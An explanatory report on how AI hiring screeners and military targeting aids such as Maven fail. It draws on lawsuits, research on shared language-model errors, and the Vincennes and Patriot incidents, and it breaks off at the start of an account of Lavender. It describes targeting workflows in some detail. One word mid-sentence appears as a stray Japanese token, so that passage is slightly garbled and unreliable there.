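# How AI Fails in Hiring and Weapons Decisions, and How Its Reliability Is Assessed

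## What reliability means and how the two kinds of system work

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applications, and armed forces use it to find targets and plan strikes on them. In both fields, most of this software is decision support, which means that it ranks, flags or recommends, and a recruiter or an officer formally decides. A wrong output can still lead to an applicant being denied a job or a bystander being killed, because people act on what the software shows them.

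Whoever assesses such a system must judge whether a particular organisation can trust it with a particular decision under current conditions. Being reliable for one decision does not make a system reliable for another. Software that finds artillery in pictures of open desert may be very poor at finding it in a city, and a program that checks nursing licences without error may be no help in judging who would make a good nurse.

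Assessors use a small vocabulary for this work, most of it from engineering, statistics and personnel testing.

| Term | Meaning | In hiring | In weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The probability that a system does its stated task correctly, under stated conditions, over a stated period or number of decisions | A program extracts the right job dates from 99 in 100 English-language résumés | A detector labels vehicles correctly in 95 of 100 daytime satellite images |
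| Validity | Whether a system's output measures what the decision needs | Polished prose is a poor measure of skill at welding | Phone contact with fighters is a poor measure of being one |
| Failure | An output or omission that breaks the stated requirement, whatever its cause | The software rejects a qualified nurse after losing her licence number | The software nominates a clinic that its database lists as a barracks |
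| Operating conditions | The inputs, users, data sources and surroundings for which an organisation has approved a system | Warehouse applications in one country, with a trained recruiter | Clear images of open terrain, with a trained analyst |
| Base rate | The share of cases that truly belong to the class sought | 5 suitable people among 100 applicants | 1 hostile aircraft among 1,000 |
| False alarm | Flagging a case that does not belong to the class | Recommending someone who cannot do the job | Labelling a farm lorry as a missile launcher |
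| Miss | Failing to flag a case that does belong | Screening out someone who can do the job | Overlooking a real launcher under a net |
| Distribution shift | A difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and those it meets in use | A model built on office résumés meets applicants for care work | A detector built on desert images meets jungle |
| Abstention | A system's refusal to decide, which passes the case to a person | An unreadable scan goes to a recruiter without a score | A weapon breaks off an attack and requests operator input |

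Reliability depends on both the system and the conditions in which it is used. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, use the engineering definition, under which a reliable system functions as intended for a given time in a given environment. A figure such as "99 per cent reliable" means little unless the time and environment are specified. The number of decisions matters just as much. One failure in 100 applications seems tolerable to a firm with 50 applicants a year, but it means 2,000 failures a year at a firm with 200,000.

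The definition of failure is deliberately wide. It covers human mistakes as well as software errors, because a nurse loses the job whether the software dropped her licence or a recruiter misread the screen. US military policy is similarly broad. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon's list of causes of failure in autonomous weapons includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines.

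False alarms and misses also hurt different people in the two fields. In hiring, a false alarm leads the employer to waste an interview or appoint the wrong person, while a miss denies a qualified applicant a job. In targeting, a false alarm can lead to civilian deaths, and a miss leaves an enemy weapon in action. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two errors, and even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when true cases are rare.

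### Consistent but invalid, accurate but unreliable

A system can give the same answer every time and still be wrong for the purpose. Suppose a screener gives a résumé 82 points on Monday and 82 again on Friday. If the points reflect resemblance to people the firm hired before, and past managers recruited mainly from two universities, the score is repeatable but measures where people studied. Similarly, if an analyst entered a building in a targeting database as a barracks in 2012 and nobody has updated the entry since, every query returns "barracks", even if the building is now used for something else.

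A high average accuracy can also hide poor performance in particular conditions. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, give the hypothetical case of a target recogniser that excels in clear weather and fails in fog. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it correctly labels 98 per cent of 900 clear images and 60 per cent of 100 foggy ones. It would label 942 of the 1,000 images correctly, an overall accuracy of about 94 per cent, but a unit using it in fog would get only 60 per cent. An average can likewise hide the errors of a résumé reader that handles the usual one-column layout almost perfectly but scrambles the few résumés that look different.

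Milder versions of the weather problem have occurred in practice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is a study of how one US Army corps developed its targeting software. Soldiers in the study recalled an algorithm that still worked but performed worse when the weather changed. They noticed the drop in performance, and the developers improved the algorithm.

Abstention is a partial remedy. If the recogniser in the example passed all 100 foggy images to an analyst, it would be right on 98 per cent of the images it did label. But the software must first detect that an image is foggy, and an analyst must have time to review the extra 100 images.

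### How a hiring screener works

Much of the public information about hiring screeners comes from companies that sell or install them. Their accounts explain the design reasonably well but are weak evidence of how well the screeners work.

The employer first sets criteria for the job, as the job site Indeed explains to its customers. The first software to process an application is then usually a parser. Cadient Talent's *Automated Candidate Screening*, a vendor's guide, describes parsing as data extraction, in which the program turns a résumé file into fields for job titles, employers, dates, skills and education. An error at this step can decide the outcome, even though parsing does not evaluate the applicant. If the parser loses the start date of a six-year job, every later step may work correctly but treat the applicant as having no experience.

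Knock-out rules then remove applications that lack a required field, a work permit, the right location or sometimes a keyword. These are ordinary fixed rules, and their great advantage is that an auditor can read them, but they make no allowance for variation. A rule that requires "registered nurse" will drop an applicant who wrote "RN" unless someone has added the abbreviation to the rule.

The remaining applicants get a score, which in the simplest case is a weighted sum. In a warehouse job example from the trade blog HR Addict, a forklift certificate is worth 30 points, two years of warehouse work 25, and availability at night 25. An applicant with the certificate and night availability scores 55, and one with the experience and night availability scores 50. If ten points move from the certificate to experience, the first applicant scores 45 and the second 60. Whoever sets the weights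 therefore decides which applicant ranks higher, perhaps without noticing.

In other products, a model trained on past data sets the weights. Some of these products update themselves based on which candidates the hiring team interviews or hires, according to *AI Resume Screening*, a career-advice page from The Big Game Hunter. This signal is convenient but doubtful, because it records recruiters' preferences, which are only a stand-in for job performance.

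Newer screeners use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. 4Spot Consulting's *What Is AI Resume Screening?* describes the steps. Software extracts the résumé's text and combines it with the job criteria in a prompt, the model evaluates the application, and more software converts the answer into a score, a summary and a list of gaps. The result goes to the applicant tracking system, the employer's database of applications. A language model handles abbreviations such as "RN" far better than a keyword rule. It can also list a gap that does not exist, or give the same résumé different scores on different runs, so its consistency also needs testing.

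Recruiters typically receive a ranked list, often with reasons attached. According to Indeed, they read this information beside the application and use their own judgement, but they can do so only for the applications they open. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads the top 30, the software has in effect rejected the other 370, even though its official role is to recommend.

### How Maven supports a strike

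The data company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. The platform grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. A senior Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The most detailed public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The CSIS account relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

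Maven starts with data from other systems. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications among the inputs. In 2024, Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The next step is fusion, in which Maven places all these feeds on a single map. An analyst quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) called the system "essentially an overlay", which is a fair description of this step. Staff previously moved information by hand between eight or nine systems.

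Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, search the incoming pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. These objects include missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes the whole staff seeing detections from satellite images in real time. Analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. A correct label does not make an object a lawful target, since a box around a lorry does not show who is inside.

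Nomination, the step that turns objects and places into proposed targets, happens in two ways. Intelligence staff prepare lists of planned targets long in advance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes staff building a database of thousands of possible targets, together with "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. Maven also proposes targets, both before and during a conflict, by cross-referencing military databases and open sources. For now, however, AI mostly helps with moving or unidentified targets, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. An outdated database entry can go uncorrected through every later step, as preliminary findings suggest happened before the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

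Accounts differ on what the language model inside Maven contributed to target nomination. When the Iran war began, that model was Claude, made by the US company Anthropic; by May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic and recruited other suppliers. Defense One describes Claude as an interface that helped synchronise other modules and did not itself recommend targets. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to generate target lists by type and rank them by strategic importance. These descriptions may both be accurate if Claude passed requests to other software that did the ranking. An assessor would need to know which software ranked the targets, because garbled summaries and bad rankings require different tests.

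Once staff have a target, Maven's recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other units that could strike it, and the user compares them on time to strike, distance and fuel. Meanwhile, a specialist known as a weaponeer pairs targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of each strike.

In the last step before a strike, Maven sends the approval request up the chain of command, and a user orders the strike from the same screen. Former officials told Albergotti that reviewers also recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign, has promised that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. After the strike, Maven displays sensor footage of the result and helps staff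 assess the damage.

### Where decision support ends and autonomous weapons begin

Under the Pentagon's definition, which DefenseScoop (2023) reproduced, an autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" after activation. An operator-supervised weapon also needs no further input, but a person can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service points out that these categories depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how advanced the machine is. By that test, Maven is not autonomous despite its AI, while Israel's Harpy drone, which has targeted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably is.

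Blanchard and Bruun note that if an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake in a decision-support system does harm only when a person believes it and acts on it. They also show how easily a system can switch between the two categories. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly complete a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

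The International Committee of the Red Cross explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that militaries have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against missiles, radars and warships, generally where no civilians were present and often with a human supervisor. It warns that these limits are loosening. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a Russian drone from 2025, as able to find and attack targets without an operator.

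The rules for a system depend on whether it is classed as a weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to build in a form of abstention: a weapon that cannot keep an attack within the intended time and area must end it or get further input from its operator. The directive also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. But it excludes systems that are not weapons, and the Pentagon maintains that Maven is not one. General Christopher Donahue, a senior Army commander, replied "Oh, absolutely" when asked whether Maven was a weapons system, according to the news site Hvylya's account of an investigation by the magazine *WIRED*. In mid-2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

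The general has a point, because if officers approve recommendations by reflex, decision support works much like an autonomous weapon, whatever it is called. Blanchard and Bruun also raise this danger.

### Volume, speed, reversibility and feedback

Both kinds of system exist because there is too much material for people to read. A popular vacancy may attract hundreds of applications. With Maven's help, US forces in Iran struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Many of those targets may have come from lists that people compiled years earlier.

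Speed matters more in targeting than in hiring. A recruiter who takes an extra day over a doubtful application loses little, but a delay in targeting can mean that a launcher has moved. The military has cut the時間 spent on clerical work and also the time available for doubt. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, passing a target digitally to a missile unit took 743 minutes in one early exercise and later took under one minute. Probasco found that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff, and that Army leaders hoped for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that load, each would have 72 seconds per decision. CSIS asserts that targeting can become faster without losing rigour, but it gives no error rates, and staff counts and times do not measure rigour.

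An employer can reopen a rejected application, at least until the post is filled, and the applicant can apply elsewhere. Applying elsewhere helps less when many employers use the same screening software, because the same flaw can lead each of them to reject the same person. A lawsuit against the software vendor Workday alleges repeated rejections of this kind. A commander can reject a nominated target at any point before the weapon is released but cannot undo the decision afterwards.

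Employers and militaries are least likely to learn of the errors most likely to seriously harm outsiders, which are misses in hiring and false alarms in targeting. Employers find out about bad hires once they start work, but they almost never find out how a rejected applicant would have done. Militaries learn of a missed launcher when it fires. A false alarm is harder to detect, because footage of a destroyed building confirms that the weapon hit but may not show who was inside. Outside groups do some of the checking, sometimes years later. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI in Somalia had reduced harm.

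## How automated hiring screening has gone wrong

Employers rarely learn about the good applicants their software rejected, so rejected applicants, researchers, and insiders who talked to reporters have exposed most of the known failures. The quality of the evidence therefore varies. The tutoring company iTutorGroup settled its case, the story of Amazon's recruiting tool rests on anonymous sources, and the largest case, against the software company Workday, is still in court.

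### A birth-date rule

The simplest failure involved an alleged age cutoff and no machine learning. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In May 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, sued the company, alleging that its application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. By the agency's count, the software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants this way in 2020.

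One applicant exposed the rule after she was rejected. She sent in the same application with a later date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. Because only the birth date had changed, the different result is hard to explain by anything except age.

The company settled in August 2023 for $365,000, or less than $1,830 per rejected applicant, and agreed to new anti-discrimination policies and training. It denied wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the facts. The software the EEOC described only compared a date with a cut-off, as a spreadsheet could, though many accounts call this the first AI discrimination settlement. The software gave the same result every time, so a consistency test would have missed the problem, but anyone who read the rule would have seen it at once.

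### A model that learned to mark down women

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the standard example of a model that learns a stand-in, or proxy, for a trait it is not supposed to use. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters first reported on the tool in October 2018, citing five people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, an Amazon team built models that rated applicants from one to five stars. The team trained the models on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

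A screening model trained on the résumés a company favoured in the past can discriminate by sex even if it isn't told an applicant's sex. If most of those résumés came from men, the model can learn to penalise words that are more common on women's résumés. Amazon's models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on men's résumés.

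Amazon's team had noticed the bias by 2015. Engineers made the models neutral to the terms they had found, but they could not be sure that the models would not rely on other proxies that no one had thought of. The models also often recommended unqualified people, so they had poor validity even apart from the bias. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

Nobody has shown that any woman was denied a job because of the tool. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, while Reuters' sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone. The case is therefore good evidence of how a model can pick up a proxy, but it does little to show that applicants were harmed. Learned models can also pick up cues unrelated to the job or to any protected trait, as some video-interview tools have done.

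### Knock-out rules that discard qualified people

Ordinary filters probably reject far more people than either of these systems did, but the evidence is mostly opinion. In 2021 Joseph Fuller, Manjari Raman and colleagues at Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture published *Hidden Workers*, which surveyed more than 8,000 workers whom employers overlook and more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. Of the executives, 88 per cent said their hiring process screened out qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs because those candidates did not match the exact criteria in the job description. The figure was 94 per cent for jobs that need some training but not a degree.

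Almost half the companies filtered out applicants with an employment gap of more than six months, whether they had been ill, caring for a child or unlucky. The rule works as designed, but a gap is a poor measure of whether someone can do the job now.

Several screening rules that each seem reasonable can together reject many capable applicants. In a hypothetical example, an employer applies five rules, each of which passes 90 per cent of capable applicants, and the rules err independently. Only 59 per cent of capable applicants would pass all five (0.9 multiplied by itself five times). An employer who checked each rule separately would see a tolerable loss of 10 per cent and might never notice the overall loss of 41 per cent.

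The survey recorded executives' estimates of how many qualified people the software rejected, not the actual number. Executives seldom see these rejections, and they used their own judgement of who was qualified. The study also predates the spread of language models, but even a model that reads applications better does not help an applicant whom a fixed rule has already removed for a gap in employment. Fuller and colleagues recommended that employers select for the skills a job needs instead of excluding people who lack a conventional history.

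### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. He is a Black man over 40 with a finance degree, and he has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. He blames Workday's screening tools, which he says discriminate by race, age and disability, though no court has found that they do.

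The surviving claims rely on disparate impact, under which a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify a practice, and prove that it caused the disparity.

The first dispute was whether a software company could be liable. The court dismissed Mobley's original complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it. On 12 July 2024 Judge Rita Lin (2024), in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools. She reasoned that employers cannot escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated such a function to it. Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional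 discrimination.

At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible case. Lin drew an inference from the number and timing of the rejections. Mobley applied for one customer-service job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. That speed is good evidence that a machine made the decision, but weak evidence of bias, because a knock-out rule about a missing certificate would reject an applicant just as quickly.

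On 16 May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which people have to opt in to. Many summaries call this a class action certification, including the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), although the article itself explains that Mobley had met only the low bar for conditional certification of a collective. The ruling was also preliminary. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), its only direct effect was that people who might want to join would receive notice of the case, and Workday could later ask the court to undo the certification.

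The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI did not recommend. Under Lin's definition of that last condition, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application and produced a result other than a recommendation to hire. In addition, either the employer must have received that result or Workday must have rejected the applicant automatically. A "low" rating from Candidate Skills Match, which compares an applicant's skills with the job posting, could qualify. The collective excludes applicants who failed only the employer's own criteria, because Workday would be no more responsible for those rejections than the maker of a spreadsheet.

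Workday objected that the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." In July 2025 the court added applicants screened by the AI features of HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before, and in December it approved a plan for notifying people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. More than 15,000 people have joined.

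Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin rejected that argument on 6 March 2026, according to the trade publication HR Dive (2026). She later refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ended, according to Law360's case-tracking page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The ruling of 22 June 2026 mainly concerned where California law applies. Lin allowed claims under the state's employment discrimination law even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also let a disability claim by a plaintiff with asthma who has survived cancer proceed. The plaintiff alleges that the software can infer illness from signals such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, which would be proxies like those in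 Amazon's tool.

In June, Judge Lin dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim because the plaintiff had added it without the court's permission, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The dismissal did not affect Mobley's own race claim and had nothing to do with how the software works. Lin also removed, for the same procedural reason, a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff.

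On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for broader classes covering race, sex, age and disability. The court has set a hearing on both questions for 9 March 2027. If the court breaks up the collective, the people who joined would have to pursue their age claims individually.

Workday's central defence is that it makes no hiring decisions. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring processes," a spokesperson told HR Dive, adding that the tools look only at job qualifications and that Workday tests them to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argued in its November filings that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined the case, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also said that the features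 at issue came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on.

Even if the tools ignore race, age and disability, they could still use proxies for them. Mobley's résumé, for instance, shows that he graduated in 1995, which roughly reveals his age. This does not show that a tool used such a clue, and the plaintiffs may have a serious problem with their evidence. Workday says that their expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, the plaintiffs still lack statistical proof of an age disparity and an expert opinion on what caused it.

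Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This undercuts any assumption that everyone who applies through Workday's platform is screened by its AI. It is weaker evidence that the AI is harmless. If an applicant's chance of an interview were 5 per cent at employers without the feature and 3 per cent at employers with it, the applicant would see almost every application fail in both groups, even though the feature had cut the chance of an interview by two-fifths.

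Better evidence probably exists, but the plaintiffs have been unable to get much of it. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied their request for Workday's bias-testing data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The data was privileged because Workday had stated that its lawyers selected it and that the tests were for legal advice. Beeler also declined to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, which it has no right to demand from them, but she did order it to produce reports on its own workforce. For now, Workday can publicly say it tests for bias without showing outsiders the results, so its assurance is of little use to an employer deciding whether to trust the tools.

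### Kistler v. Eightfold

A second lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, concerns whether applicants had a right to know about their scores, which avoids the difficulty of proving bias. Eightfold sells software that evaluates job applicants for employers. The plaintiffs, who filed in California in January 2026, allege that Eightfold builds profiles and scores without adequate disclosure (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). According to HR Dive, they also claim that it used unverified third-party information to rank people by their "likelihood of success". Eightfold has said that it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide, and that it does not scrape social media.

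The case relies on the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970 mainly to deal with credit files but which also covers reports for employers. Under the Act, an employer must tell an applicant that it will obtain such a report and get written permission. It must also give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of the report. The company that compiled the report must let people dispute errors.

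The main legal question is therefore whether an AI-generated score counts as a consumer report. The plaintiffs have a stronger case if Eightfold gathers outside information and uses it to evaluate people for many employers, as a background-check company does, than if it only processes what an employer already has, as ordinary office software does. They don't need to show that any score was wrong or biased.

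A win for the plaintiffs could still improve reliability, because an applicant who saw her profile could notice that the software had left out six years of experience or confused her with someone else. At present she receives only a rejection, so she can't tell whether the software made a mistake or she was a poor match.

### How one flaw can shut a person out of many employers

Applying elsewhere protects a job seeker from faulty screening software only if other employers' software makes different mistakes. Suppose each employer's software wrongly rejects a capable applicant 20 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten employers all wrongly reject the same applicant is about one in 10 million. If all ten use the same software with the same settings, and the same flaw causes every rejection, the chance is 20 per cent. Engineers use the term common-cause failure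 when one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

A shared vendor is the most obvious way for this to happen, and more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. But employers may also make the same mistakes if they buy from different vendors, because language models from different companies tend to err in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

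The researchers then had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of real résumés and job descriptions, drawn from 60 résumés and 30 descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairs themselves. The models again tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction. For these résumé ratings, whether two models came from the same company made little difference to how similar their errors were, so an employer that chooses a different supplier from its competitors cannot assume its model's errors will be independent of theirs.

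To see how this could affect applicants, Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of the same pool for the same job. The table shows the share of applicants who get no interview at any of 20 firms. The first and last figures follow from arithmetic, and the middle one comes from the simulation.

| How the 20 firms rank applicants | Share with no interview anywhere |
|---|---|
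| Each firm ranks at random, independently | About 0.3% |
| Each firm uses a randomly chosen language model | About 20% |
| All firms use the same model and get the same ranking | 75% |

Not all of these exclusions are errors, since good screeners should agree to reject applicants who are unsuited to the job. Random ranking would be a bad way to hire. The simulation also used a small pool of résumés, and its models date from 2024 or earlier.

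In a second simulation from the same study, each firm had one vacancy and each applicant could accept one job. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked more, on average, when every firm used the same model, which complicates the case against shared software. The favoured applicants received many offers and took the ones they preferred, and firms then moved on to the next people on the list. The number of vacancies did not change, so shared software mostly affected who got them. Employers did worst when they all used the same model, because they were less likely to hire the applicants whom the human raters scored highest. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company, because those models' greater accuracy outweighed the similarity of their errors.

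Sending more applications also helped less when firms shared a model. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one. When all firms used the same model, sending 30 only doubled the chance. Applying repeatedly does little for someone the shared model ranks low.

A newer paper, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), suggests that the burden falls more heavily on older people. The researchers gave ten openly available models a job vacancy and two applicant profiles, and asked which applicant to call for an interview. They did this for 76 occupations. In each pair, they made eight versions of one profile, changing the name to signal race and sex and the graduation date to signal age. They counted a person as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose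 that person less than half the time. If the models' preferences were independent coin flips, this would happen to about 1 per cent of people.

The figure was 5.6 per cent for models that developers had not yet trained to follow instructions, and 17.3 per cent after that training. Much of the increase probably reflects better assessments, since the trained models gave more weight to skills and experience and so more often picked the same candidate as the stronger one. But this cannot explain why versions of a profile whose graduation date implied an age over 45 were excluded in 20.1 per cent of cases, against 14.5 per cent for versions that implied an age under 35.

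The percentages may not carry over to commercial screeners, because the profiles were simplified, the jobs usually required a degree, and the models were small enough to run on a single chip. They also don't show what happened to Mobley, whose case concerns different software. An employer can't detect the problem by testing only its own screener, because the pattern appears only when someone runs the same applicants through several employers' systems and compares the rejections.

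## How weapons decision support has gone wrong

Two failures of targeting software, one in 1988 and one in 2003, are the best explained because governments published the findings of their inquiries. Both systems applied fixed rules, not machine learning, to radar data and showed the result to crews who had at most a few minutes to act. The public record on newer, AI-based systems is thinner and relies heavily on unnamed officers and officials.

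### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter about to attack. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that gathers radar tracks, gives each one a number and helps the crew decide what to fire at.

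Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official US investigation, could check the crew's memories against data Aegis had recorded. Several of the crew remembered an aircraft descending and speeding up as it approached the ship, but the recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. The crew had misread or misreported correct data from Aegis.

The error began when a sailor reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, though the recordings contained no such code from the airliner. Fogarty attributed this to the sailor leaving his equipment set to the airport at Bandar Abbas, which Iranian fighters also used, and so picking up a military aircraft on the ground there. After someone had called the contact an F-14, others in the dark and noisy control room interpreted new information to fit that label. Fogarty's report suggests that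 stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

Fogarty concluded that the captain of the Vincennes might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. On this evidence, the crew gave the machine's data too little weight, although people often cite the incident as an example of trusting a machine too much.

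The system's design may still have contributed to the mistake. The ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so a sailor had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen during a gun battle. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look at adding this information to the large displays. Aegis may also have confused the crew by changing the airliner's track number. In a 2001 paper on data quality in two disasters, Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma describe how the system reassigned the airliner's first number to a distant military aircraft. When the captain asked about the old number, he may have received accurate information about the military aircraft instead of the airliner.

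Aegis therefore worked as designed, but the ship and its crew together failed to tell an airliner from a fighter. Testing only the radar and software would not have revealed this failure.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar was tracking his aircraft and fired a missile at the radar, which turned out to belong to a Patriot battery.

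The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Patriot classifies an object by comparing its flight path with stored criteria for different kinds of weapon. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad because they covered such missiles anywhere in the world, and nobody had narrowed them to the weapons Iraq was likely to have.

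A second check, an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, should have caught the error. The battery received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery also lacked some of the codes it needed for these queries. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no good way to compare their picture of the sky with anyone else's.

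The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their exercises had focused on recognising generic threats and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its course was changing. But waiting would have been a serious mistake if the object had been a missile aimed at them.

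In the F/A-18's case, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile where there was none. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) recounts that an officer ordered the crew to ready their launchers, intending to keep control of the decision to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode rather than manual, it fired once the launchers were ready.

In a January 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, described a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up. But in Iraq in 2003, Patriot units faced only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

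These figures make Patriot look excellent when measured per flight but alarming when measured per engagement. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, so Patriots left 99.995 per cent of friendly flights unharmed, the figure that matters to a pilot about to take off. A crew deciding how far to trust an alarm needs something closer to the share of engagements that were against friends. If the nine missiles and two aircraft are counted as 11 engagements, that share was two of 11, or 18 per cent.

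The board also pointed out that about 60 Patriot units made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, which created many chances for a mistake. Over two million observations, an error with a probability of one in a million would be expected to happen twice.

### Lavender

The main account of Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza, comes from six Israeli intelligence officers, whose claims the journalist Yuval Abraham published in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. According to the officers, Lavender gave most residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known members and looked for those characteristics in other people. Being in a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise a person's score.

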